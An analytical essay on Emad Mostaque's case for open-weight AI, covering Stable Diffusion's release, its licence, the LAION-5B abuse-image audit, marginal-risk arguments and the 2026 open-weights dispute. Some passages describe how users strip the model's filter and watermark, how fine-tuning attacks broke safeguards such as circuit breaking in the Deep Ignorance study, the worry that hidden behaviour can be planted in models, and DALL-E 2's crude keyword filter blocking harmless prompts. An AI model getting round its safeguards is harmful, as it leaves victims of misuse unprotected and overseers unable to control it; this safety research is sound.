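# Emad Mostaque's case for open-weight AI and against closed labs

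## Who Mostaque is and what open and closed models are

Emad Mostaque is a British-Bangladeshi businessman and former hedge fund manager who founded Stability AI, a London company best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. He ran the company until March 2024. From 2022, he argued that developers should release powerful AI models to the public, so that anyone can download a model, run it on their own machine and change it. The leading companies at the time mostly did not do this. OpenAI, the San Francisco company that launched ChatGPT in November 2022, kept its strongest models on its own servers and let people use them only by sending requests to those servers.

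Mostaque gave three main reasons for openness. In a written statement that Stability AI (2023) sent to a US Senate subcommittee, he argued that open models are safer because outside researchers and public authorities can examine them, while users of a closed model have to trust its developer. He also considered open models more democratic, and told the columnist Parmy Olson, in a piece that ran in the Taipei Times in August 2022, that "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto" should not control such models. Finally, he argued that countries need their own models, which companies selling privately to other businesses have little reason to make. "Who's building the Japan model, or the India model", he asked on the technology podcast No Priors, in the episode *How can we make sure that everyone has access to AI* (2023).

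### From hedge funds to Stability AI

Mostaque was born in Jordan, left after about a month, and lived in Bangladesh until he was seven, then moved to Britain. He was running his own hedge fund by 23, according to *Emad Mostaque, unleashing AI* (2022), a profile on the website of the financial company Mercury. How he came to work on AI is known mainly from his own account. He said on No Priors that after his son was diagnosed with autism, he assembled a team that used AI to search the medical literature for treatments. During the COVID pandemic, he asked companies for their AI models for a research project, and some of them refused.

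He then began to support other people's open work, giving jobs, grants and computing time to developers around EleutherAI, a research community that was building open language models, and to makers of early image generators. On paper, Stability AI dates from November 2019, but Mostaque says it really started about two years later, when he decided that a company could hold these scattered groups together better than a loose collective.

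In September 2022, after Stable Diffusion came out, the investment firms Coatue and Lightspeed led a $101 million funding round that valued Stability AI at $1 billion, according to Mathews and Garfinkle (2024) in *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI's 'complicated' founder*. Eighteen months later, Mostaque resigned as chief executive and director. Stability AI announced that he was leaving "to pursue decentralized AI", while Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Stability AI's Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny*, pointed to quarrels with investors and the departure of senior staff.

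### Weights, and who holds them

Almost everything in the dispute over open and closed models comes down to one kind of file. A neural network, the type of program behind modern AI, passes numbers through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called a bias. For inputs x₁ to xₙ that gives

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

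and the unit passes on a value computed from this sum. A large weight means that an input counts for a lot in the result. In everyday use "weights" covers the biases too, as the High Court of Justice's *Glossary of Terms* (2025) notes.

Training sets these values automatically. It starts with random values, then repeatedly compares the network's output with the target output from the training data and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The result is a file of numbers that a fairly short program can load and run. Running the model doesn't require the training data, so a developer can release the weights without the data.

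Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through the developer's service, either on a web page or through an API, which lets their programs send requests to it. Open data means publishing the data a model was trained on, which many developers who release weights do not do.

A base model is trained on a large general dataset and can serve many purposes. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to change what it does. The Senate statement calls the result a "custom" model. Training a base model takes a supercomputer, but fine-tuning can be done on a single good graphics card, so a published base model is very valuable to people who could never have trained one.

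### The release of 22 August 2022

Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the words. Earlier programs of this kind worked directly on the pixels. In December 2021, researchers at CompVis, a computer vision group at the universities of Munich and Heidelberg, and Patrick Esser of the company Runway published a method that needs less computation. It compresses the image, removes the noise from the compressed version, and expands the result. A picture 512 pixels square shrinks from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, a forty-eighth as many, based on the dimensions in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*.

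That saving let the model run on a home computer. The denoising network has 860 million weights, and the whole model is a file of "a few gigabytes" that needs 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. Training took far more hardware. The researchers used 256 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the standard processor for the job, for a total of 150,000 chip-hours, or about three and a half weeks running continuously. The training images came from lists compiled by LAION, a German non-profit whose full collection holds 5.85 billion image links with captions. LAION had published the lists, so the release was unusually open about its data too.

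Mostaque's company, Stability AI, supplied the computing power, on a cluster it rented from Amazon. The picture agency Getty Images later sued Stability, and in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) the High Court of Justice found from emails and chat logs that the company had also funded the model, taken some part in its development and publicised the launch. However, CompVis had posted the weights and code on its own pages at GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. The licence listed Robin Rombach (a CompVis researcher who later joined Stability), Esser and unnamed contributors as copyright owners. Stability published the later versions itself, starting with 2.0 that November.

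The licence lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the model, commercially or otherwise, and states that this permission is irrevocable. *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Esser, 2022) also lists forbidden uses, which include breaking the law, exploiting minors, spreading falsehoods to harm others, harassment and giving medical advice. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must apply the same bans to those who receive it.

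Besides the licence, the release included a filter. The program that comes with the weights sends each finished picture to a second, smaller model trained to spot explicit content, and replaces the picture with a different one if that model flags it. The program also stamps an invisible watermark into the image to mark it as machine-made. Both features are ordinary, readable code on the user's own disk, and a user can remove them by deleting the relevant lines. Stability's announcement said that users could readily adjust the filter, and the researchers advised against building products on the weights without further safeguards. Two weeks earlier, Apolinário Passos, who worked at Hugging Face, had warned the team in a chat that somebody might take the open model, make "horrible things" without the safeguards and post them under the Stable Diffusion name.

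OpenAI, by contrast, ran DALL-E 2, the best-known image generator of that summer, on its own servers. Its rules banned violent, adult and political images, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* describes filters on prompts and uploads, automated and human monitoring, and measures to stop the model from producing realistic faces of real people. Users who kept trying to break the rules risked suspension, NPR (2022) reported, and after a free allowance they paid $15 for 115 images. OpenAI admitted users gradually and still had a waitlist on the day Stable Diffusion came out, as its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) shows. Olson tested the difference in practice. DALL-E 2 would not depict specific individuals or the war in Ukraine, but with Stable Diffusion she made a "photo" of Tom Cruise walking through Ukrainian rubble.

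### What a download permits

Suppose an illustrator wants a program that draws the way she does. She downloads the Stable Diffusion code and weights, and can then generate pictures offline. She scans some of her drawings, writes a caption for each and resumes training from the published weights. This training shifts the weights a little towards her style, and she saves the result as a new file. If the filter keeps blocking her life drawings, she can remove it. She can also post her version online for others to build on if she attaches the list of forbidden uses.

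With DALL-E 2, she could have typed prompts and uploaded pictures to edit, but she could not have retrained the model or switched off a filter. All her requests would have passed through OpenAI's systems.

The developers lose every control they would have had over a hosted service. They cannot see what the illustrator generates, refuse a request, close her account, send her a better filter or take the model back. The licence reserves a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but they have no means of doing so when the file is on a disconnected computer. They could sue her for breaking the terms, but only if they found out.

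Stability offered the same model both ways, as a download and through a paid website, DreamStudio. Many users were angry when it launched version 2.0, which was trained on data with sexual images filtered out. Mostaque replied that anyone could retrain the model on whatever images they liked, and people who preferred the old version still had it on their disks. Stability later stopped serving versions 1 and 2 through its API, so customers of the service lost access to them, but downloaded copies still worked. Stability also kept at least one model closed while Mostaque was in charge. In November 2023, it released a version 1.6 that people could use only through its servers.

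### Why "open source" is a disputed name

Mostaque usually called this open source, and so did many others. On the day the model came out, the programmer Simon Willison described it as "completely open source" in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* (2022). There are two good reasons to object to the term.

One obstacle to calling Stable Diffusion open source is its licence's list of forbidden uses. By the long-standing definition, an open-source licence may not rule out particular purposes, however bad. The RAIL Initiative, which is behind this family of licences, avoids calling them open source. Its *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* uses the label "Open RAIL" for licences that allow free use and redistribution but restrict behaviour. The Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD*, written to be compatible with Stable Diffusion's licence, states that it "is not a free software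 license" because of its section on prohibited uses. Stable Diffusion's licence could have been different. In a July 2022 chat, Mostaque told colleagues that Rombach and Esser wanted to use the Apache licence, a standard open-source licence with no such list.

The other objection to calling these models "open source", which would have applied even then, is that weights are not source code. Source code is the text a programmer reads and edits to make a program. Weights are more like the finished product, millions of numbers that nobody can read, and remaking them takes the data, the training code and the chips. Stable Diffusion's first version came fairly close to meeting this objection because its data lists were public. By the XL series of 2023, Stability's documentation no longer described how the models had been trained. "Open-weight" is the safer term because it means only that the weights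 are available.

Mercury's profile also criticised the licence for letting companies build closed products on top of the model, which the licence for Linux, the open operating system, restricts. This complaint is weaker, because Apache and several other accepted open-source licences allow the same.

### The record, and his stake in it

Mostaque's case has to be pieced together, much of it from podcasts and press interviews, where he talked fast and often loosely. The most orderly version is the Senate statement of May 2023, a company document with a covering letter from him. Stability AI (2023) sent a similar statement to a House subcommittee the same month.

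In all of these he was arguing for something he was also selling. Stability charged for DreamStudio and its API and, according to the Senate statement, adapted its open models for paying organisations. It pitched itself to investors as an open alternative to OpenAI. Mostaque acknowledged the overlap on No Priors, where he spoke of a moral duty to make the technology available to everyone and said in the same answer that it made a good business. He also named private and regulated data as one of the company's two strengths, because a bank or a hospital can run an open model on its own premises. This selling point is also the Senate statement's argument about data security.

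None of this makes his arguments wrong, and OpenAI had a financial interest in the closed approach. It matters most for claims that rest only on his word. In February 2023 he said that Stability had more computing power available to it than Microsoft or Google, counting national supercomputers. Mathews and Garfinkle found that the company had been behind on its Amazon bills until the 2022 investment arrived, and that computing costs were depleting its cash again by mid-2023. In June 2023 Forbes accused him of exaggerating his Oxford degree, his partnerships and his part in creating Stable Diffusion, as PetaPixel's *So Many Things Don't Add Up* (2023) recounts. He rejected the charges, but his own description of Stability's role in Stable Diffusion had changed. In a June 2022 email asking for an investor's support, he called it "our cutting edge open image model". A year later, on the day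 Forbes published, he described Stability as "a collaborator in the development of the first release".

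## The claim that open models are safer

Mostaque considered secrecy more dangerous than wide access to powerful AI, whereas many people who worried about the technology in 2022 wanted fewer people to have it. His safety argument, made in parts across interviews and the Senate statement, has four premises: outsiders can inspect an open model, while users of a closed one have to trust its developer; people with bad intentions will get the technology anyway; a model's behaviour comes from its training data, so developers can leave dangerous material out; and many small models are safer than one giant one.

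### Inspection and trust

Stability AI argued in its statement to the Senate that outsiders who audit an open model can look for risks early and build new safeguards. It added that a closed developer may not disclose how it trained its model or how the model works.

Much of this argument is sound. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues agreed in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that researchers need weights for several kinds of work on security and on explaining how models reach their outputs. Companies also regularly retire their closed models, after which nobody can repeat earlier experiments on them.

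But to find out whether a model exaggerates a bias in its training data, a researcher needs the data as well as the weights. Mostaque made a similar point in December 2024, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Emad Mostaque on the Intelligent Internet and Universal Basic AI*. The most downloaded models on Hugging Face were then the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and he said that nobody had any idea what was inside them. He worried that somebody could plant hidden behaviour in such a model during training and nobody would detect it. His premise therefore requires open data as well as open weights, and few open-weight models come with open data.

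### The audit of LAION-5B

Stable Diffusion more or less met it, and the history of its data is the best test of the premise. In 2023, keywords in the image descriptions of a public dataset led a researcher to suspect that the dataset contained child sexual abuse material. Fortune (2023) reports that the researcher tipped off David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studies online abuse.

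*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) examined LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training images. Thiel compared digital fingerprints of the pictures with databases of known abuse images, searched for pictures similar to the matches, and ran classifiers, so that nobody on the team had to view the material. He found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008 (404 Media, *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*). That is about one for every 1.8 million links. The true number is probably higher, because the team checked only part of the dataset (SiliconANGLE, *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset*, 2023).

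Outsiders could not have inspected DALL-E 2's training data in this way. OpenAI said that it did not use LAION's data, but the public could not check. A closed developer can also find problems by inspecting its own data, sometimes sooner than outsiders would. Fortune (2023) reported that Google built its image generator Imagen on a LAION dataset, audited the data, found pornography and racist slurs, and decided in 2022 not to release the model.

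The open route was slow. LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of abuse images in their data on a public chat server as early as 2021, but the audit came out in December 2023, sixteen months after Stable Diffusion was released. LAION then took the dataset down, but other people had copies. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that an open dataset is hard to clean when no central body hosts the images. The models were a bigger problem because nobody could remove an older version of Stable Diffusion from the computers of people who had already downloaded it, even if websites stopped hosting it.

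### Weights that nobody can recall

Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, had objected to the release within weeks. In September 2022 she wrote to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office. Eshoo called the release "unsafe" and wrote that Stability "knew or should have known" that people would misuse the model. Users had already posted pictures of violently beaten Asian women, and pornography that in some cases showed real people. She thought others were probably making sexual images of minors on their own computers, where nobody could count them. The full letter is on Vote Smart's website.

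She noted that users could easily get around the filter by changing the code. She also quoted a message in which Mostaque told users who wanted offensive pictures to make them "on your own GPUs" (graphics processors) once the model was released. She compared AI to nuclear technology, which has both peaceful and terrible uses, and asked the White House to consider export controls. Because the model came from German researchers and a London company, such controls would presumably have had to apply to the American websites that hosted the files.

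Eshoo overstated her case when she wrote that Stability took "no discernable steps" against misuse, since her own letter mentions the licence and the filter. But she was right that misuse would follow. *Generative ML and CSAM*, a later report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-safety group Thorn, found that people had used these open image models and techniques to make child sexual abuse material.

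The problem Eshoo identified weakens the inspection argument. When outsiders find a flaw in a hosted model, the developer can fix it for every user at once. A fix to an open model reaches only the users who want it, and Eshoo was worried about the users who would not.

### Would bad actors have it anyway?

Mostaque said in December 2024 that people use an open base model "for good things, they use it for bad things". But he thought that such models were bound to appear, and he talked more about that than about bad actors.

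Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, three researchers at MIT, had answered this in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They accepted that image generators for offensive content would probably have come eventually, but "not this soon", and argued that delay gives regulation and safety work a chance to keep up. Mostaque's own forecast supports them, because it implies that Stable Diffusion brought open models forward by years. He said on No Priors that he had expected the big companies to keep their models closed for four or five years before somebody released one openly. Stable Diffusion came out less than five months after OpenAI's paper on DALL-E 2.

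Whether bad actors would "have it anyway" also depends on what they have now. Kapoor and colleagues call the relevant quantity marginal risk: the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. To assess it, they propose six steps:

1. Name the threat, who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm occurs without open models.
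3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Show what open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applied its steps for assessing risk to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found six of them incomplete. The six may still be right, but on their own they do not show that open models increase the risk.

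Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases themselves. They rated the marginal risk as low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find and fix the holes first. They rated it as considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop and cruder AI tools had existed for years, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 such images of women. But open models could run on a laptop or even a phone, and they made it much easier for unskilled people to target a particular person. Casper and colleagues noted that three to five photographs of somebody were enough to fine-tune a model. The premise is therefore weak for image generators, the kind of model that made Mostaque famous.

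Marginal risk is a fair way to judge a single release, but it can mislead over a series of them. Each open model adds to the tools already available, so the next one seems to add less risk. A developer could correctly find that each release adds little risk while the total risk grows. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework also does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

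### Leaving the dangerous material out

Mostaque's main technical answer to misuse was to choose the training data carefully. "You are what you eat", he said of AI models in December 2024. He argued that developers who did not want a model to know about nuclear or biological weapons should keep the subject out of its data, and that a medical model needs no more than a doctor learns between kindergarten and medical school. The Senate statement describes a similar practice at Stability, which removed potentially unsafe images from the training data of the Stable Diffusion versions it developed alone.

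His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, asked whether a capable model might fill in the gaps by itself. Mostaque acknowledged that a strong model could work out "just about anything" from documents a user gave it along with a question. But he thought few people would give it weapons material, and that this was "relatively controllable".

Eight months later, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the idea. For *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), they trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A program flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. In the strictest version, the team removed all the flagged documents, which made up about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a small classifier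 reviewed the flagged documents for the final phase and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

They tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but relevant to weapons. A model could score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest of the four answers, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no loss of general knowledge.

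The team then attacked the models as anyone with the weights could. They fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology for up to 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models resisted throughout. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, typically break within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's processing of harmful topics. It failed quickly even when the team fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopedia text. This is the best evidence for Mostaque's data premise. Filtering the training data leaves no separate safeguard for users to delete, whereas they could delete Stable Diffusion's filter.

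Filtering did not stop everything, though. The filtered models still did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped here, but no defence held when fine-tuning was combined with supplied text. This is the route Mostaque called controllable. The operator of a hosted model can watch for it, but nobody monitors a downloaded one. The danger is smaller when the text is easy to find, because the attacker could read it without the model.

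Filtering also does little against toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. They add that 10,000 training steps is "not a very large amount" and a determined attacker could train for longer. They have more hope that the cost of good data will deter attackers, since the biology documents and test questions they used had cost over $200,000 to make. Their models were also small and weak for their time, so the result may not carry over to the strongest ones.

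The data premise is much weaker for images. An attacker needs only a handful of photographs of someone, and most people have that many online. Thiel's report also warned that a model can combine the concepts of sexual activity and children even if abuse images had little influence on its training. To prevent that, a developer has to remove a whole subject from the training data. Stability had done this with sexual images in Stable Diffusion 2.0, but users could retrain the model.

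### Many small models

On No Priors, Mostaque described two routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. He said the big labs were building one huge model from the whole internet and then trying to make this "massive elder god of weirdness" obey. He preferred millions of models that work together and reflect the diversity of humanity, and thought they would be more likely to share human aims.

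This argument has some merit. When thousands of products depend on the same model, they can all fail in the same way at once, and Kapoor and colleagues list protection against this as a benefit of open models. But a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. Stable Diffusion was far smaller than the leading language models, and its small size made it harder to police.

Mostaque himself said in the same interview that small models are less dangerous but "the combination of them may not be safe", and that nobody knew yet. He had just told his hosts that combining versions of Stable Diffusion produced better faces and fingers. If combined models gain useful abilities, they may gain harmful ones too, and testing each model separately would not reveal them. By December 2024 he was more worried about AI running out of control in decentralised systems than in the big laboratories. His example was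 an AI agent that could obtain its own computing power.

### The limits he accepted

Mostaque never argued that developers should release everything. In February 2023 he wanted them to register any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, as with dual-use biology, and an international team to work out how to test such models. The Senate statement suggested that cloud companies report very large training runs. It also accepted that "extremely powerful models may require additional safeguards", such as security guidelines for their developers. Securing a model largely means preventing theft of its weights, which seems pointless if anyone can download them. The statement therefore seems to leave room for keeping some models closed, though it does not say so explicitly.

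In March 2023 he also signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. He later said he had signed because he wanted more public discussion. By December 2024 he thought it was too late for a pause, because neither companies nor governments could risk falling behind.

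In that interview he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at about 50%, over an indefinite period. Mostaque agreed when Labenz summed up his position as controlled access to the most advanced models and open release of models good enough for everyday use. He thought regulating access to the most capable models made sense but would be very difficult. He also said that Stability had built a speech model but withheld it as too dangerous because a familiar voice is so persuasive, a decision the public had to trust the company to make.

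### The dispute of July 2026

Much larger companies revived the argument in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the best American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and there were reports that US officials might ban American companies from using such models. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". The letter had 25 signatories at first (Fortune, 2026) and 235 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). EleutherAI, Google and OpenAI signed it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the only leading laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

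The letter's safety argument is close to Mostaque's. Closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", while many researchers can examine open ones, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. The letter adds that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as their attackers'. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users were finding vulnerabilities with open models, but the letter assumes that attackers use advanced AI. It concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

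Anthropic replied on 27 July with "Our position on open-weights models", written by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He opposed a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he rejected the idea that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The letter's claims about safeguards are more cautious than the idea he rejected, and mostly use the word "may". Its claims about defence are confident, and Amodei had a strong counterexample to them. With a capable enough model, attackers might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. A software company can send out a fix overnight, but vaccinating a population takes years even if everything goes well.

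Both sides had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and the signatories included Nvidia and Amazon, which sell the chips and computing time that open models run on.

Both sides also wanted models tested, so they agreed on more than the headlines suggested. The letter asked for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wanted mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Waiting for evidence of harm can be reasonable for a hosted model, because the developer can still change it or shut it down, but with open weights the evidence would come after people had made their copies. Mostaque's concessions put him closer to Anthropic on this point than to the companies that had taken up his argument. An American rule alone would not have kept Kimi K3 off the internet, and Amodei admitted that the tests would have to be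 global, with the Chinese government's agreement.

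## The claim that open models are more democratic, and the criticism of OpenAI

Mostaque also complained that nobody had chosen the closed laboratories. He expected AI to become infrastructure that people everywhere would need for work, schooling and healthcare, and he thought a few private companies should not decide who may use it and for what. If developers publish their weights, those companies lose that power. He was objecting to this power when he complained to Olson, in August 2022, about "self-appointed people in Palo Alto".

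He made the case at greater length that winter on the TWIML AI Podcast (transcribed in swyx backup pod's *emad*). He said that a few people in San Francisco were making decisions about this infrastructure for everyone. He also said that companies that depend on advertising would use AI to make manipulative ads, and that Western companies would spread Western norms, making AI "a colonial tool in some ways". One of his examples was a DALL-E 2 feature meant to reduce bias. When a prompt did not specify gender or race, OpenAI's software added them, so a user who asked for a sumo wrestler might get an Indian woman.

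The host, Sam Charrington, raised the usual objection that something so powerful and dangerous needs controlling. "So who are you to control it?" Mostaque asked. He compared the closed labs to the US government when it classified cryptography as a weapon. He also called the restrictions racist, arguing that anyone who withholds the technology must think Indians or Africans cannot use it responsibly. The charge of racism is weak, because OpenAI withheld DALL-E 2's weights from Americans too. His question about who decides is harder to answer, since neither Indians nor most Americans had any say in the decision.

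### The exclusion of Ukraine

Mostaque's main example was OpenAI's treatment of Ukraine, which he was still citing in November 2025. OpenAI restricted what people could ask DALL-E 2 to draw and excluded customers based on where they lived.

The restriction on subjects came to light in August 2022, when a user complained in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Ukraine prohibited as a keyword*, of getting a warning for putting the word "Ukraine" in a prompt. The user had wanted a portrait of a Ukrainian, unrelated to the war, and prompts naming France or Italy had worked. OpenAI probably blocked the word on purpose, since Olson reported that month that DALL-E 2 refused politically sensitive topics such as Ukraine. The filter was also crude. The same user had received warnings for Camille Pissarro and Emily Dickinson, apparently because their surnames contain vulgar words. OpenAI admitted on a help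 page, *I received a warning while using DALL·E 2. Will I be banned?*, that the filter would sometimes flag innocent prompts. It had lifted the ban on the word "Ukraine" by early February 2023, according to the news site Vice.

The restriction on users lasted longer and got more attention. When ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, people in Ukraine, Russia, Belarus, Iran, China, Afghanistan and Venezuela could not use it. The block seems to have covered DALL-E as well. Mezha Media reported that Oleksandr Bornyakov, Ukraine's deputy minister of digital transformation, did not know the reason at first. OpenAI then wrote to his ministry that the cause was sanctions on Crimea and the Russian-occupied parts of Donetsk and Luhansk. Sundries' *OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Ukraine* relays an interview with the Ukrainian edition of Forbes in which Bornyakov said that OpenAI could not tell users in those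 areas from users in the rest of the country.

OpenAI was vaguer in its public reply, telling reporters that it wanted to offer its technology everywhere, but "conditions in certain countries make it difficult or impossible for us to do so". Ukrainian News' *ChatGPT chatbot starts working in Ukraine* (2023) reports that ChatGPT became available in Ukraine, except in the occupied territories, on 18 February 2023, eighty days after its launch.

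Mostaque's account changed over time. On the TWIML podcast in late 2022, he said that OpenAI had banned Ukrainians from DALL-E 2 and removed Ukrainian subjects from it, which was broadly right. In January 2023, he told Smith that the ban on users was "fundamentally wrong" (*OpenAI's actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI's Emad Mostaque*, 2023). Smith was discussing ChatGPT at that point in the article, but Mostaque was talking about an image model, so a reader could easily mistake the two restrictions for one.

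By November 2025, Mostaque was telling a larger version of the story. In The Tea with Myriam François' *The Last Economy* (2025), he said that OpenAI had banned Ukrainians and Ukrainian content from DALL-E "for six months", that "nobody knows" why, "and so we built" Stable Diffusion. OpenAI had given the Ukrainian government its reason in early 2023. About six months passed between the forum complaint and the opening of ChatGPT, but those events concern different restrictions on different products. The ban also cannot explain why anyone built Stable Diffusion, because its researchers had published the underlying method in December 2021, before DALL-E 2 existed, and released the model in the same month as the forum complaint. When Mostaque explained on No Priors how he came to fund image generators, he talked about COVID research and a picture his daughter had made, and did not mention Ukraine.

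The example still supports his main point. OpenAI's difficulty in complying with sanctions shut out all of Ukraine while it was at war. Ukrinform's *Ukraine removed from list of countries where Chat GPT is not available* quotes the responsible minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that it took "official letters, calls and a meeting with the management" to change this. Few users could negotiate at that level. Some Ukrainians used foreign phone numbers to get round the block, which was unnecessary for anyone who had downloaded Stable Diffusion. Mostaque accepted that OpenAI was within its rights as a private company, and said that without Stable Diffusion there would have been no alternative. But OpenAI was responding to government sanctions, so the story is better evidence of the danger of depending on a single supplier than of the company's arrogance.

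### Why OpenAI closed its research

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit that wanted to democratise AI. In 2019 it took $1 billion from Microsoft to pay for computing, Olson notes, and gave Microsoft first rights to commercialise its discoveries. It still released some models, including CLIP, which connects words with images and which the first Stable Diffusion used to interpret prompts. OpenAI had published CLIP's weights but not its training data.

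OpenAI did not disclose even the size of GPT-4 when it launched the model in March 2023. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that the more pressing reason was competition, since GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a long time to make and many others wanted to do the same. The other reason was safety, which he expected to matter more as models became more powerful. He said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly, and that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

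Sutskever's candour helps Mostaque's case, because protecting a lead over competitors is a private interest. The safety reason is more serious, but it does not show that OpenAI is the right body to make the decision. Two months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that stopping the open-source movement "would be a real shame" (Fortune, 2023), but that superintelligence would probably need global rules. Mostaque had reached a fairly similar position by December 2024.

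Mostaque hoped that Stable Diffusion would push OpenAI to become more open, and predicted on the TWIML podcast that it would open-source DALL-E 3, but OpenAI kept that model closed. In January 2025, however, Altman said that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source, and in August it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, under the Apache licence. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on biology and cybersecurity to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Sutskever's forecast was therefore too sweeping, but OpenAI still keeps its strongest models closed.

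### Using, building and deciding

People who call open models democratic may mean that many people can use them, that many people can build with them, or that the public shares in decisions about their release. Mostaque switched freely between these meanings, and his arguments support some of them much better than others.

Closed services are good at reaching many users. DALL-E 2 began with 200 testers and had 1.5 million users by 28 September 2022, when OpenAI dropped the waitlist, according to ARTnews' *DALL-E 2 Art Bot Open to All* (2022). ChatGPT passed a million users in its first week. A website is also easier to use than a file of weights that needs a good graphics card. The advantage of open weights for users is that nobody can deny them access.

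The claim that open models are more democratic is strongest when it concerns who can build on them. DreamBooth, a method of fine-tuning an image model on a few pictures of one person or thing, needed 48 gigabytes of graphics memory when developers first adapted it to Stable Diffusion. Three weeks later they had cut this to eight, Mostaque said in a November 2022 interview, Weights & Biases' *Emad Mostaque*, so it could run on an ordinary gaming computer. Outsiders could do nothing comparable with DALL-E 2.

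Olson's objection concerns the third meaning. She agreed that monopolies should not be the sole gatekeepers of AI, but was uneasy about the phrase "democratizing AI". She wrote in the Taipei Times that making something cheap or free is not democracy, because democracy relies on governance, and she saw little evidence of oversight for Stable Diffusion. Mostaque replied that several thousand developers and supporters had deliberated on the chat service Discord about when it would be safe to release the model. Olson conceded, "So that is something", but added that the model's use would now be largely unpoliced.

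The process was not very democratic. The people on Discord were volunteers and enthusiasts, and nobody had elected them to speak for the artists whose work was in the training data or for people who might appear in fake pictures. Mostaque also described the decision differently a few months later, when he said on the TWIML podcast that he had left it to the CompVis researchers and their colleagues: "you guys get to decide and we will advise." The Discord members may have influenced the date, but by this account a handful of developers made the decision.

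Stability acted much like any other company when it released version 2.0 that November. Fortune (2022) reported that it filtered out sexual images, made pictures of celebrities harder to generate, and stopped letting users imitate particular artists by name. There were good reasons for some of these changes, but users complained that Stability was becoming a gatekeeper itself. Mostaque told Mercury that people online were 1% of the public, that he was building for the other 99%, and that "I know this is the right move". A self-appointed person in Palo Alto could have defended restrictions in the same way. Stability did loosen the filter within weeks, in version 2.1.

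His better answer was that people who disagree can "fork" an open project, meaning they can copy it and develop it their own way. His interviewer at Weights & Biases, Lukas Biewald, pointed out that a serious fork might need computing power from Stability. Mostaque agreed, and said that Stability had "a lot of control" for the moment but that no single entity should have it, whether Stability, OpenAI or Google's DeepMind. He planned to make EleutherAI independent, and it became a non-profit institute the following March.

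Forking gives people with the necessary skill and hardware a valuable way out, but it is not a vote. A woman whose face someone else puts in fake pornography has no say in the model's release and cannot opt out of its effects.

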